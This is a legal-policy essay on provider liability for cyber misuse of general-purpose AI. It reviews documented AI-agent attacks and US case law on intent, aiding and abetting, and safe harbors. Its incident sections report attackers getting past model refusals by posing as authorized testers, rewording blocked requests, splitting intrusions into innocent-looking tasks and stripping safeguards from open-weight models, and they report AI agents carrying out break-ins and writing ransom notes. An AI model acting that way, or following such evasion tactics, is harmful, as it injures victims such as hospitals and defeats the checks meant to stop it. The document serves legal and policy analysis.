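# When General-Purpose AI Providers Should Be Legally Responsible for Cyber Misuse by Their Users

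## How general-purpose AI is misused for cyberattacks, and what the law must decide

A general-purpose AI model is a program that people can use for very different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or looking for weak points in a computer network. A provider is a company that develops such a model and makes it available to others. Providers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are the best-known American ones.

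Much of what these models can do in computer security is dual-use, meaning useful for both lawful and unlawful ends. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's login page is as useful to a thief as to the technician who will repair it. Downstream cyber misuse occurs when someone outside the company uses its model to prepare or carry out an unlawful attack on computers, data or networks. The attacker is plainly liable, but attackers are often anonymous, abroad or penniless, so victims and legislators look to the provider, which is easier to find and has assets. The law must decide when the provider should be liable too. An attack by a provider's own agents during testing, like the intrusion in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is a different wrong from downstream misuse because the company itself was running the system that broke in.

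Nobody knows how common downstream misuse is. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. It grades 146 of them as confirmed, and cautions that some of the rise may only reflect increased reporting, since it counts published reports. The security firm Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, and 84% of the ransomware victims in that survey had faced attackers who used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The survey figure deserves less weight because victims rarely see what attackers typed into an AI system and a security firm has a commercial interest in the result.

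### The supply chain

Several companies can stand between a model's provider and its end user. The provider trains the model on very broad data, then uses further techniques to improve its abilities. A handful of developers dominate the frontier, and several of them work closely with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centers do the computing (Ramakrishnan 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). A cloud host may also sell access to the model under its own contracts. A business customer, such as a software firm, may then build a coding assistant on top of the model. The firm's program sends requests through an application programming interface (API) and identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. A fine-tuner, which may be the same firm or another, trains the model further on specialized data, and this can also change its safeguards.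 Often the chain is shorter. For example, a subscriber to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deals with Anthropic directly.

Each of these companies makes choices that can help or hinder an attacker, so a court could split the blame. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Lior thinks hosts and deployers may also share responsibility if their own choices contributed to the harm.

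A provider can be wrong about who its user is, because criminals trade in access to other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, which thieves collect wherever customers have left them exposed, such as in public code or inside phone apps. Brokers pass the keys on to fraudulent resellers or to attackers. Whoever holds a key can use computing at the owner's expense and stay hidden, because the activity appears under the owner's name. The paying customer may therefore be a victim too. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but secretly routed its customers to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

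What a provider can do about misuse depends mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, so the provider can log requests, refuse them and cut users off. The security literature usually calls such a model "closed", which in CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* means that users can reach it only through its developer's own interface. The provider of an open-weight model has published its numerical parameters, called weights, so anyone can download the model and run or change it without the provider seeing what they do.

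Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a provider that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, AISI's testers just asked again a few times. Some people publish "abliterated" versions of models, with the refusals removed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that these versions had almost no guardrails in a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse. There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and some safety research,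 including AISI's, needs access to the weights.

Open-weight models are also capable enough to matter. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, did about as well on attack tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British institute and its American counterpart of a Moonshot model that was about to go open-weight. The model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so a well-run real network would be harder to attack.

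For now, hackers of all skill levels seem to work mostly with hosted models. Cisco's Talos group concluded this from chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The material included histories from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the sample may overrepresent hosted models.

### Documented attacks

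The fullest accounts of AI-assisted attacks come from the providers, which hold the logs. But the providers are describing their own vigilance, and each sees only the part its own model played in an operation.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data for extortion from at least 17 organizations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen records, calculated how much ransom to demand based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the goal, the preferred methods and a standing instruction file, which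 falsely described the user as an authorized security tester working under official support contracts. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and, unlike most ransomware gangs, never encrypted the victims' systems. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Anthropic banned the accounts and, in response to the case, began building a classifier (an automated filter) for this kind of activity. It did not explain what first revealed the operation. The timing suggests that its existing filters were not designed to detect this pattern.

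Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more ambitious campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password works, and handed them to separate instances of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

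Human operators chose the targets and approved the key steps: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials and selecting which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work. They too had posed as security professionals working for legitimate firms on defensive tests. In this case Anthropic does say how it discovered the attack, whose sustained pace set off its detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

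Later cases are larger. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and through it took data from about 200 of its customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The operators set general goals and handled the extortion, often without understanding the networks they were stealing from. Anthropic says it detected and banned the accounts but doesn't say how. It also reports that the attackers ran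 secondary attacks using one stolen customer key for roughly three weeks.

State services have automated too. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognized it. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. By contrast, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator whose agents helped automate more than 100 attacks and compromise 27 organizations.

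Outsiders sometimes find misuse that providers' reports do not cover. In June 2026, researchers at OALABS published an analysis of more than 1,000 agent sessions in which one attacker used Claude Code and Codex to breach at least 14 companies. The researchers had the logs by luck. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) recounts that the attacker had copied the agents onto a server he had broken into, and that the server's owner noticed, downloaded his working directory and passed it on. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer. The attacker typed instructions as vague as "recon this", and he also asked Claude to edit his resume, which included his full name.

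The attacker also used the familiar excuse that he was running an authorized test. Thousands of security professionals truthfully say the same every day. Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, and he got around most of them by rewording his requests. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that nobody can tell lawful from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intent. That seems slightly too strong, since no honest tester needs to know how to make money from stolen data. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked about this, but he already had the data by then.

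### The legal questions

A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack can seek compensation through civil liability. In American courts, it generally wins its lawsuit if it shows that its account is more likely true than not. Criminal liability leads to punishment by the state, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For serious crimes, the prosecutor must normally also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, which is much harder to prove against an AI company than against an extortionist who used its product under false pretenses.

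Most civil liability also requires fault, but carelessness can be enough. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. In a misuse case, much of the dispute would be about what reasonable care requires, such as whether the provider should have asked the supposed tester for the hospital's written permission. American judges developed these rules as part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and the rules apply to a new technology before any legislature has acted on it. Ramakrishnan expects them to govern the leading models until legislatures act, and defends negligence as the best main basis for doing so.

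Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for harm no matter how careful it was. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall even if the crew took every precaution. Under a strict rule for AI, a provider would have to pay for a hospital's losses from a cyberattack that used its model, even if the provider had the best safeguards in the industry. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. Some forms are strict, but others are close to negligence because deciding whether a design is defective often means asking whether a reasonable alternative existed.

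Under secondary liability, a person can also be liable for someone else's wrong if they helped or encouraged it, as a getaway driver is for a robbery. Providers give attackers real help, but they give everyone the same help, and courts usually require proof that the helper knew about the wrong. Actual knowledge is what a company in fact knew, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats it as knowing because a careful company would have found out. If nobody at the company opened an alert, its contents would probably count as constructive knowledge.

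Causation has two parts. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, which in a negligence claim means if the provider had taken proper care, not if the model had never existed. The court also asks whether the link between the carelessness and the harm is close enough to justify liability. A provider would point to the user's crime, because another person's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation. It is less likely to do so when the crime was the foreseeable danger that made care necessary.

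The documented attacks give mixed evidence on whether an attacker needed a particular provider's model. The man in the OALABS logs apparently lacked the skill to carry out his attacks without AI. But Uren thinks he could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. If so, a ban might only have made him switch models. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which Claude operated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some attackers may use different models at different stages. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a group that used agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX, Moonshot and others against more than 400 Latin American financial targets. A bank suing over that campaign would have to work out which provider's model carried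 out which part of the attack.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability, often only if it takes specified steps. Under American copyright law, for example, websites can avoid damages for what their users upload if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material once they learn of it. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI providers that monitor for misuse and act on what they find.

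### Three test cases

The rules are easier to compare on fixed facts, so the three invented cases below all concern an attack on a hospital. The damage in them is realistic. In November 2026, a suspected ransomware attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe forced doctors to postpone surgeries, suspend some cancer treatments and return to pen and paper (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). The report does not suggest that AI played a part.

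In Case 1, a customer whose real identity the provider does not know opens an account for a hosted model and poses as a security tester hired by a hospital. With the model's help, the customer breaks into the hospital's network, copies patient records and demands money to keep them private. The hospital shuts systems down to contain the intrusion, postpones operations and pays for the clean-up. The provider had no earlier warning about the account. The case is close to Anthropic's extortion case of August 2025, except that it has only one victim. The attacker uses his own account, so the case does not raise the further problem of a stolen key and its innocent owner.

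Case 2 has the same attacker, lie and hospital, but the provider's misuse monitoring (automated and human review of how people use the model) had flagged the account for suspected hacking before the attack, and the provider left it open. The published threat reports contain no clear example, which is unsurprising because providers write them and have little reason to publicize such failures. The OALABS logs come closest, since the attacker carried on after ten policy violations, but a block on a single request is a weaker warning than a flag on the whole account.

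In Case 3, the attacker does the same thing to the hospital with an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines. Either the attacker or a stranger who posted the altered version online has removed the model's safeguards. The provider has no account to flag, no logs to read and no way to switch the model off. A court could blame it only for what it did before or at release, such as how it tested the model, how hard it made the safeguards to remove, and whether it should have published the weights at all. The provider could hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed the safeguards, since AISI describes this as often easy.

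## The view that only intent should make a provider liable

On the narrowest view of provider liability, the hospital in all three cases should pursue only the attacker, unless it can show that the provider intended its model to be used for crime. It would not be enough to show that the provider was careless, or that it knew some of its customers were criminals, as every large provider does.

The moral case for this view is that an attacker who extorts a hospital chooses the victim, lies to get help and demands the money, while the provider sells him the same tool it sells everyone. Most people already reason this way about older tools. Phone companies know that fraudsters use phones, but people don't expect them to pay for the victims' losses.

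The economic case is probably stronger. A provider earns a subscription fee from a programmer, but much of the value of the programmer's work goes to other people, such as the patients of a hospital whose software is now more secure. If the provider had to pay for its worst customers' crimes while collecting only a small share of the benefit the rest create, it might charge more or refuse security work altogether. An intent rule is also easy to follow, since a company controls what it advertises and which customers it seeks, but not what millions of users type.

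The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a related argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill (later vetoed) that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. He argued that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Ng therefore held that liability should fall on whoever builds the harmful application, not on the developer of the base model.

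Ng's argument protects providers less than it seems to. It moves liability to whoever builds the application but doesn't limit it to intent, so the builder could still be liable for carelessness. The leading providers build applications too, and much of the documented misuse ran through two of those applications, Claude Code and Codex. The motor comparison also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a motor maker never sees the motor again after selling it.

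### Copyright law, from the Betamax to *Cox*

American law comes closest to a pure intent rule in copyright, where film and music companies have spent decades trying to make toolmakers pay for their customers' copying. Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four, although a majority of the justices had at first voted against Sony, according to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The Court held that a company may sell copying equipment if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, and that recording a program to watch later was such a use.

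In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court limited the protection that the Betamax decision gives to companies whose products have lawful uses. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that people used mainly for piracy. The appeals court thought the Betamax decision protected the companies because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court disagreed. When a product has lawful uses, a judge can't infer bad intent from the product alone, but the company can still be liable if its own conduct reveals that intent. These companies had advertised to users of earlier piracy services, built no filters, and relied on heavy use of the software for their revenue.

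Meanwhile, federal appeals courts had been using a looser test. Since 1971, as Ochoa explains, they had held a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it, whether or not it wanted anyone to infringe. Sony's music business and other record companies relied on that test when they sued Cox Communications, an internet carrier with about six million subscribers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned music piracy by subscribers of Cox, an internet provider. A firm working for the record companies traced pirated songs to particular internet connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox responded with escalating warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service permanently after 13 notices. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands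 for not paying their bills. The record companies quoted Cox employees who preferred to keep the revenue. Cox answered that its system had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about.

The jury found Cox's infringement willful and awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeals court set the award aside because it rejected one of the two theories of liability, that Cox had profited directly from piracy it could supervise. But it upheld Cox's liability on the other theory, that Cox had knowingly served infringers.

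In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended the service to be used that way. Under the ruling, a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The first is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, such as advertising. The second is to show that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and its warnings discouraged piracy. Knowing about infringing accounts and failing to close them did not amount to intent.

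Congress had created a copyright safe harbor for carriers that cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The record companies also argued that this safe harbor would serve no purpose if carriers were never liable for keeping such customers. The majority replied that creating a defense to liability does not create the liability itself. The same statute also provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against a company that says it did nothing unlawful.

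Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but saw no good reason for the majority to recognize only two routes to liability. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says that a competitor has just cut him off after years of piracy. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which lets a court infer intent when a company acts knowing that a wrong is substantially certain to result. Cox was not liable under her approach because each notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password could have used to pirate.

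*Cox* does not bind courts in hacking cases. The justices interpreted the Copyright Act, using their earlier copyright decisions and patent law as guides. A hospital would sue under a hacking statute or under state tort law, which each state's highest court has final authority to interpret. It could also claim negligence, which *Cox*, a case about secondary liability, did not address.

Lawyers will cite *Cox* anyway, and Ochoa expects defendants to try it in trademark cases. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's advisory, argues that the decision strengthens AI developers' defenses when users generate infringing material, as long as the developers don't market or steer their tools toward infringement. A judge could apply the same reasoning to hacking tools, but would be just as free to follow Sotomayor.

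### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, the closest claim the hospital could bring is that the provider aided and abetted the attack. The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. The family alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

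The justices ruled unanimously against the family. To succeed, the family had to show that someone committed a wrong, that the companies were generally aware of their part in an unlawful activity, and that they knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The justices accepted that the Islamic State had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But they found no sign that the companies had knowingly helped with the nightclub attack. The companies had treated the group's supporters like their other users, at arm's length and with indifference, and the family could not identify a legal duty to expel customers who use a service for crime.

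Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other. Liability requires conscious and culpable participation, but a person who does participate can be liable for harms well beyond the acts they helped with. The Court based its test on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a break-in. She had kept his books and helped sell stolen goods.

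Two years after *Taamneh*, the Mexican government lost a similar claim against American gunmakers, which it accused of aiding dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. Kagan had little doubt that such sales happen and that the makers know it. But Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale or rogue dealer, and the makers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers. A merchant who knows that some fraction of customers will misuse the goods is not an accomplice unless he promotes the crime in some way. The Court also rejected Mexico's complaint that the makers could have designed serial numbers that criminals cannot remove, which weakens the case for a hospital suing over removable safeguards in Case 3.

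Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because a federal statute shields gunmakers from ordinary negligence claims over criminal misuse. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the justices did not need to consider whether the gunmakers had been negligent. The statute covers guns, not software, so the decision helps an AI provider only against a claim that it was an accomplice.

A seller can become a conspirator in a buyer's crime. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939, Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, and was selling them illegally through addicts and dealers.

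The volume showed that the company must have known. It was a conspirator because it also encouraged the trade. It offered 50% discounts on narcotics and sold in bulk lots that many competitors did not list. In 1936 the federal narcotics bureau warned the company that convicted doctors were buying from it and asked it to stop listing lots of 5,000. The company complied, but it kept the lots of 1,000 and put a red sticker on a letter to Tate suggesting that he stock up and save. When the bureau later suggested dropping the discounts, the company built them into its prices.

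The nature of the goods mattered as well. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Falcone*, the Court had cleared people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Morphine was different because it was dangerous and the law already restricted it. A general-purpose model looks more like sugar, since many people use it for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. The comparison is weaker for a provider that reserves its best hacking features for vetted professionals, because it has already judged those features dangerous in the wrong hands.

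An AI version of *Direct Sales* might involve a provider that learns from the police that a customer is extorting hospitals, and responds by raising the customer's usage limits and offering a volume discount. *Taamneh* left room for this kind of claim. The law firm Freshfields points out that providing routine services "in an unusual way" could count as aiding and abetting, and that the Court cited only *Direct Sales* in support. For example, in a pending D.C. Circuit (2026) case, victims of an Iraqi militia allege that drug and medical-equipment companies paid the militia cash bribes and supplied extra goods off the books through the health ministry it controlled. The companies asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case.

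Courts have not settled how much a helper must know to be liable. Mentzer (2025) finds that courts, including the Supreme Court in *Taamneh*, have drawn different mental-state tests from much the same precedents, and proposes a sliding scale to reconcile them. A provider that left a suspicious account open could therefore be liable in one court but not in another.

The hospital would also need a law that allows the claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, accused Cisco of helping to build a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find and torture them. Justice Sotomayor's dissent recounts the complaint's allegations that Cisco pursued the contract knowing its purpose, designed the system to identify Falun Gong members, and marketed it in China as useful for the crackdown.

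Cisco won in June 2026 without the justices deciding whether the allegations against it were true. A six-justice majority held that courts may no longer create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It also held that victims cannot sue for aiding and abetting torture under a 1991 statute, because the statute does not mention aiding and abetting. Two of the three dissenters agreed that the 1991 statute does not allow such suits, but disagreed that the missing words were decisive. The civil provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, does not mention aiding and abetting either, so after *Cisco* a hospital would probably have to bring an aiding claim under state law. Supporters of an intent rule have some reason to object to this result, because they believe a company that deliberately built a tool for abuse should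 be liable.

### Criminal law on hacking tools

Criminal law uses a similar standard. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires member states to criminalize making or distributing programs whose primary purpose, by design or adaptation, is to commit hacking offenses. The supplier must also intend someone to use the program for such an offense. The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but settled on the word "primarily" because they feared prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program had none. The article expressly excludes tools for authorized security testing. The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems uses much the same two tests.

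A general-purpose model does not meet the purpose test, even if many criminals use it. WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller promoted on hacking forums in 2023 as a tool for writing malicious software and scam emails, would probably meet both tests. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Both the intent view and Ng's sensibly support action against WormGPT's seller but not against EleutherAI.

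Britain goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply an article, including a program or data, either intending that it help someone commit a hacking offense or believing that it is likely to. Crime need not be the tool's main purpose, and a supplier can believe misuse is likely without wanting it. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider mitigating factors for dual-use tools, such as whether people widely use the tool for lawful work. Even so, a provider whose staff read a customer's logs, concluded that he was probably a criminal and kept serving him might face some risk of prosecution. It is unclear whether answering requests through a hosted model counts as supplying an article, and a prosecutor would have to show that someone senior enough to represent the company held the belief.

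### NSO Group

WhatsApp's lawsuit against the Israeli company NSO Group is an example of a civil case against a toolmaker that took part in the misuse. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. WhatsApp sued in 2019 after attackers used a flaw in its app to deliver the spyware to about 1,400 users. WhatsApp based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, California's equivalent and its own terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

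Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp against NSO in December 2024. She found that NSO, which sold its program to governments, had itself misused WhatsApp's systems to reach its targets, so WhatsApp did not need to prove that NSO was an accomplice to those customers. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that a jury awarded about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025.

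In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The same ruling permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The ban may hurt NSO more than the damages. NSO had told the judge that such a ban could put it out of business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*.

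NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, and was still filing briefs in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction, citing a declaration from a Meta investigator who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. Hamilton refused on 16 October 2026. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts, fearing they would help spyware companies hide, and that the judge wanted clearer proof.

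No published evidence suggests that a leading AI provider behaves like NSO. Providers ban hackers when they catch them. The NSO case is an extreme one, in which the company helped carry out the intrusion, and an intent rule easily covers it.

### What a provider can see

The hard question for this view is whether an AI provider resembles an internet carrier. Cox knew which connection an infringing song had passed through, and its main remedy was to cut off everyone who shared that connection, which could be a whole dormitory. The provider of a hosted model receives each request in readable form, so it can refuse to write a ransom note and still help the same customer with a spreadsheet. One refused request harms an innocent user much less than losing internet access.

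The provider's model also generates the help that the user receives. In *Taamneh*, the platforms carried other people's content, and their recommendation systems matched any of it to any interested user. The companies screened almost nothing before it was posted, and their inaction counted heavily in their favor. When Claude Code collected passwords inside a victim's network, Anthropic's computers were running the model that selected the steps. That is harder to call inaction, even though the company did not know what was happening.

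Defenders of the intent rule have good replies. A provider can read a request without knowing what it is for, as the espionage group's innocent-looking jobs and the bogus security testers showed. The provider also may not know who sent the request, because the account's key may be stolen or the account may belong to a software firm with thousands of users of its own. In the software firm's case, the AI provider is in a similar position to Cox, which supplied regional internet companies that had their own users. That was part of Sotomayor's reason for siding with Cox.

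Supporters of this view can also say that running a model for a customer is an ordinary service. *Taamneh* compared social media with phone networks. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court remarked that a phone company would not normally count as an accomplice to a drug deal, even if its conference-call feature made the sale easier. A provider that could stop a crime does not necessarily want it to happen. Cox, too, could have closed the accounts at issue in its case. If society wants companies to intervene, the argument goes, legislators should create and define that duty instead of leaving juries to invent it after an attack. Basing liability on knowledge might also lead providers to learn less about how their models are misused.

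These replies work well for a provider that was deceived but less well for one that ignored a specific warning, because the *Cox* version of the intent rule treats both alike. Supporters could adopt Sotomayor's version, which counts near-certain knowledge of a particular crime as intent. Providers would then be liable for the worst behavior but not for honest mistakes. A company that only thought an attack was likely, and did not check, would still escape liability.

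### The three test cases

In Case 1, the provider is not liable under either version of this view. It believed, or had no particular reason to doubt, that it was helping a security tester. It gave the attacker the same service it gave everyone else and did nothing to promote extortion. The hospital can sue the attacker if it can find him.

The two approaches can give different results in Case 2. Under *Cox*, the provider still wins, because it only knew of suspected hacking and failed to act. Under the aiding-and-abetting approach, the result depends on what the flag revealed. An automated alert for "suspected hacking" that nobody opened falls well short of near-certain knowledge. If an employee had read the draft ransom note and left the account open to keep the revenue, a court could infer intent. Special treatment of the customer would make the hospital's case much stronger, as it did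 the case against Direct Sales.

The provider would also avoid liability in Case 3. It released a general-purpose model publicly, knowing only that someone would probably remove the safeguards and misuse it. *Smith & Wesson* suggests that such general knowledge is not enough for liability, even when a safer design was available. The stranger who posted the altered version would face the same test of intent, so they would not be liable if they published it for safety research, but might well be if they advertised it to ransomware gangs.

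## The view that providers should be protected if they meet set conditions

Under an intent rule, a provider can watch misuse happen and do nothing without being liable to the victim. People who favor a safe harbor would protect a provider only if it met conditions that legislators set in advance, such as checking who its customers are or closing accounts that it knows attackers are using. A provider that met those conditions would be safe from lawsuits even when an attack succeeded.

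Protection under set conditions appeals largely because it is predictable. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides years afterwards what a careful company would have done, already knowing that the user who posed as a security tester was an extortionist. The provider had to guess beforehand whether the jury would expect an identity check, a phone call to the hospital or a ban on password testing. If the conditions are published, the provider's engineers know what to build and its insurer knows what it is insuring. New companies arguably gain the most because they can't afford years of litigation, although they may not be able to afford to meet expensive conditions either.

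A safe harbor can also get companies to do things that no regulator has ordered. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* makes this argument about an early version of a California bill, which offered limited liability protection to developers who documented a genuine effort to meet independent evaluators' standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the same bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), argues instead that companies with immunity have less reason to be careful, and that injured people then have to bear losses they are not responsible for.

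A careful provider would usually win a negligence case even without this protection, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The protection mainly lets a legislature or certifier decide before an attack how much care is enough, instead of leaving that to a jury afterwards. This is good for the public if the required steps prevent attacks. If they are weak or out of date, a victim such as a hospital bears losses that a jury would have made the provider pay. Computer security is hard to cover with a fixed list. Anthropic, for example, began building a filter for the kind of extortion it reported in August 2025 only after finding a case, so a list written that spring would probably have left out that filter.

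Safe harbors also differ in strength. Full immunity ends the hospital's case, while an affirmative defense ends it only if the provider proves that it met the conditions. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker still, since the hospital can overcome it with evidence that the provider was careless despite meeting the conditions.

### Three existing safe harbors

Online services already have three well-known safe harbors. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main American rule for what users post. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act covers piracy by users. In the European Union, Articles 4 to 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover all kinds of illegal content.

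| | Section 230 (1996) | Section 512 (1998) | DSA, Articles 4 to 8 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Online services, against most civil claims and state charges over content that someone else provided | Carriers, caches, hosts and search tools, against copyright damages for users' infringement | Carriers, caches and hosts, against liability for users' illegal content |
| What it requires | Nothing | A working policy of cutting off repeat infringers; hosts must also name a contact for complaints and remove material promptly after a valid notice | Hosts must act promptly once they know of illegal content; carriers must not select or change what they carry |
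| What forfeits it | Helping to create the unlawful content | Ignoring the policy, notices or known infringement; for hosts, also profiting directly from infringement they can control | Leaving content up despite knowledge; taking an active role in the content |

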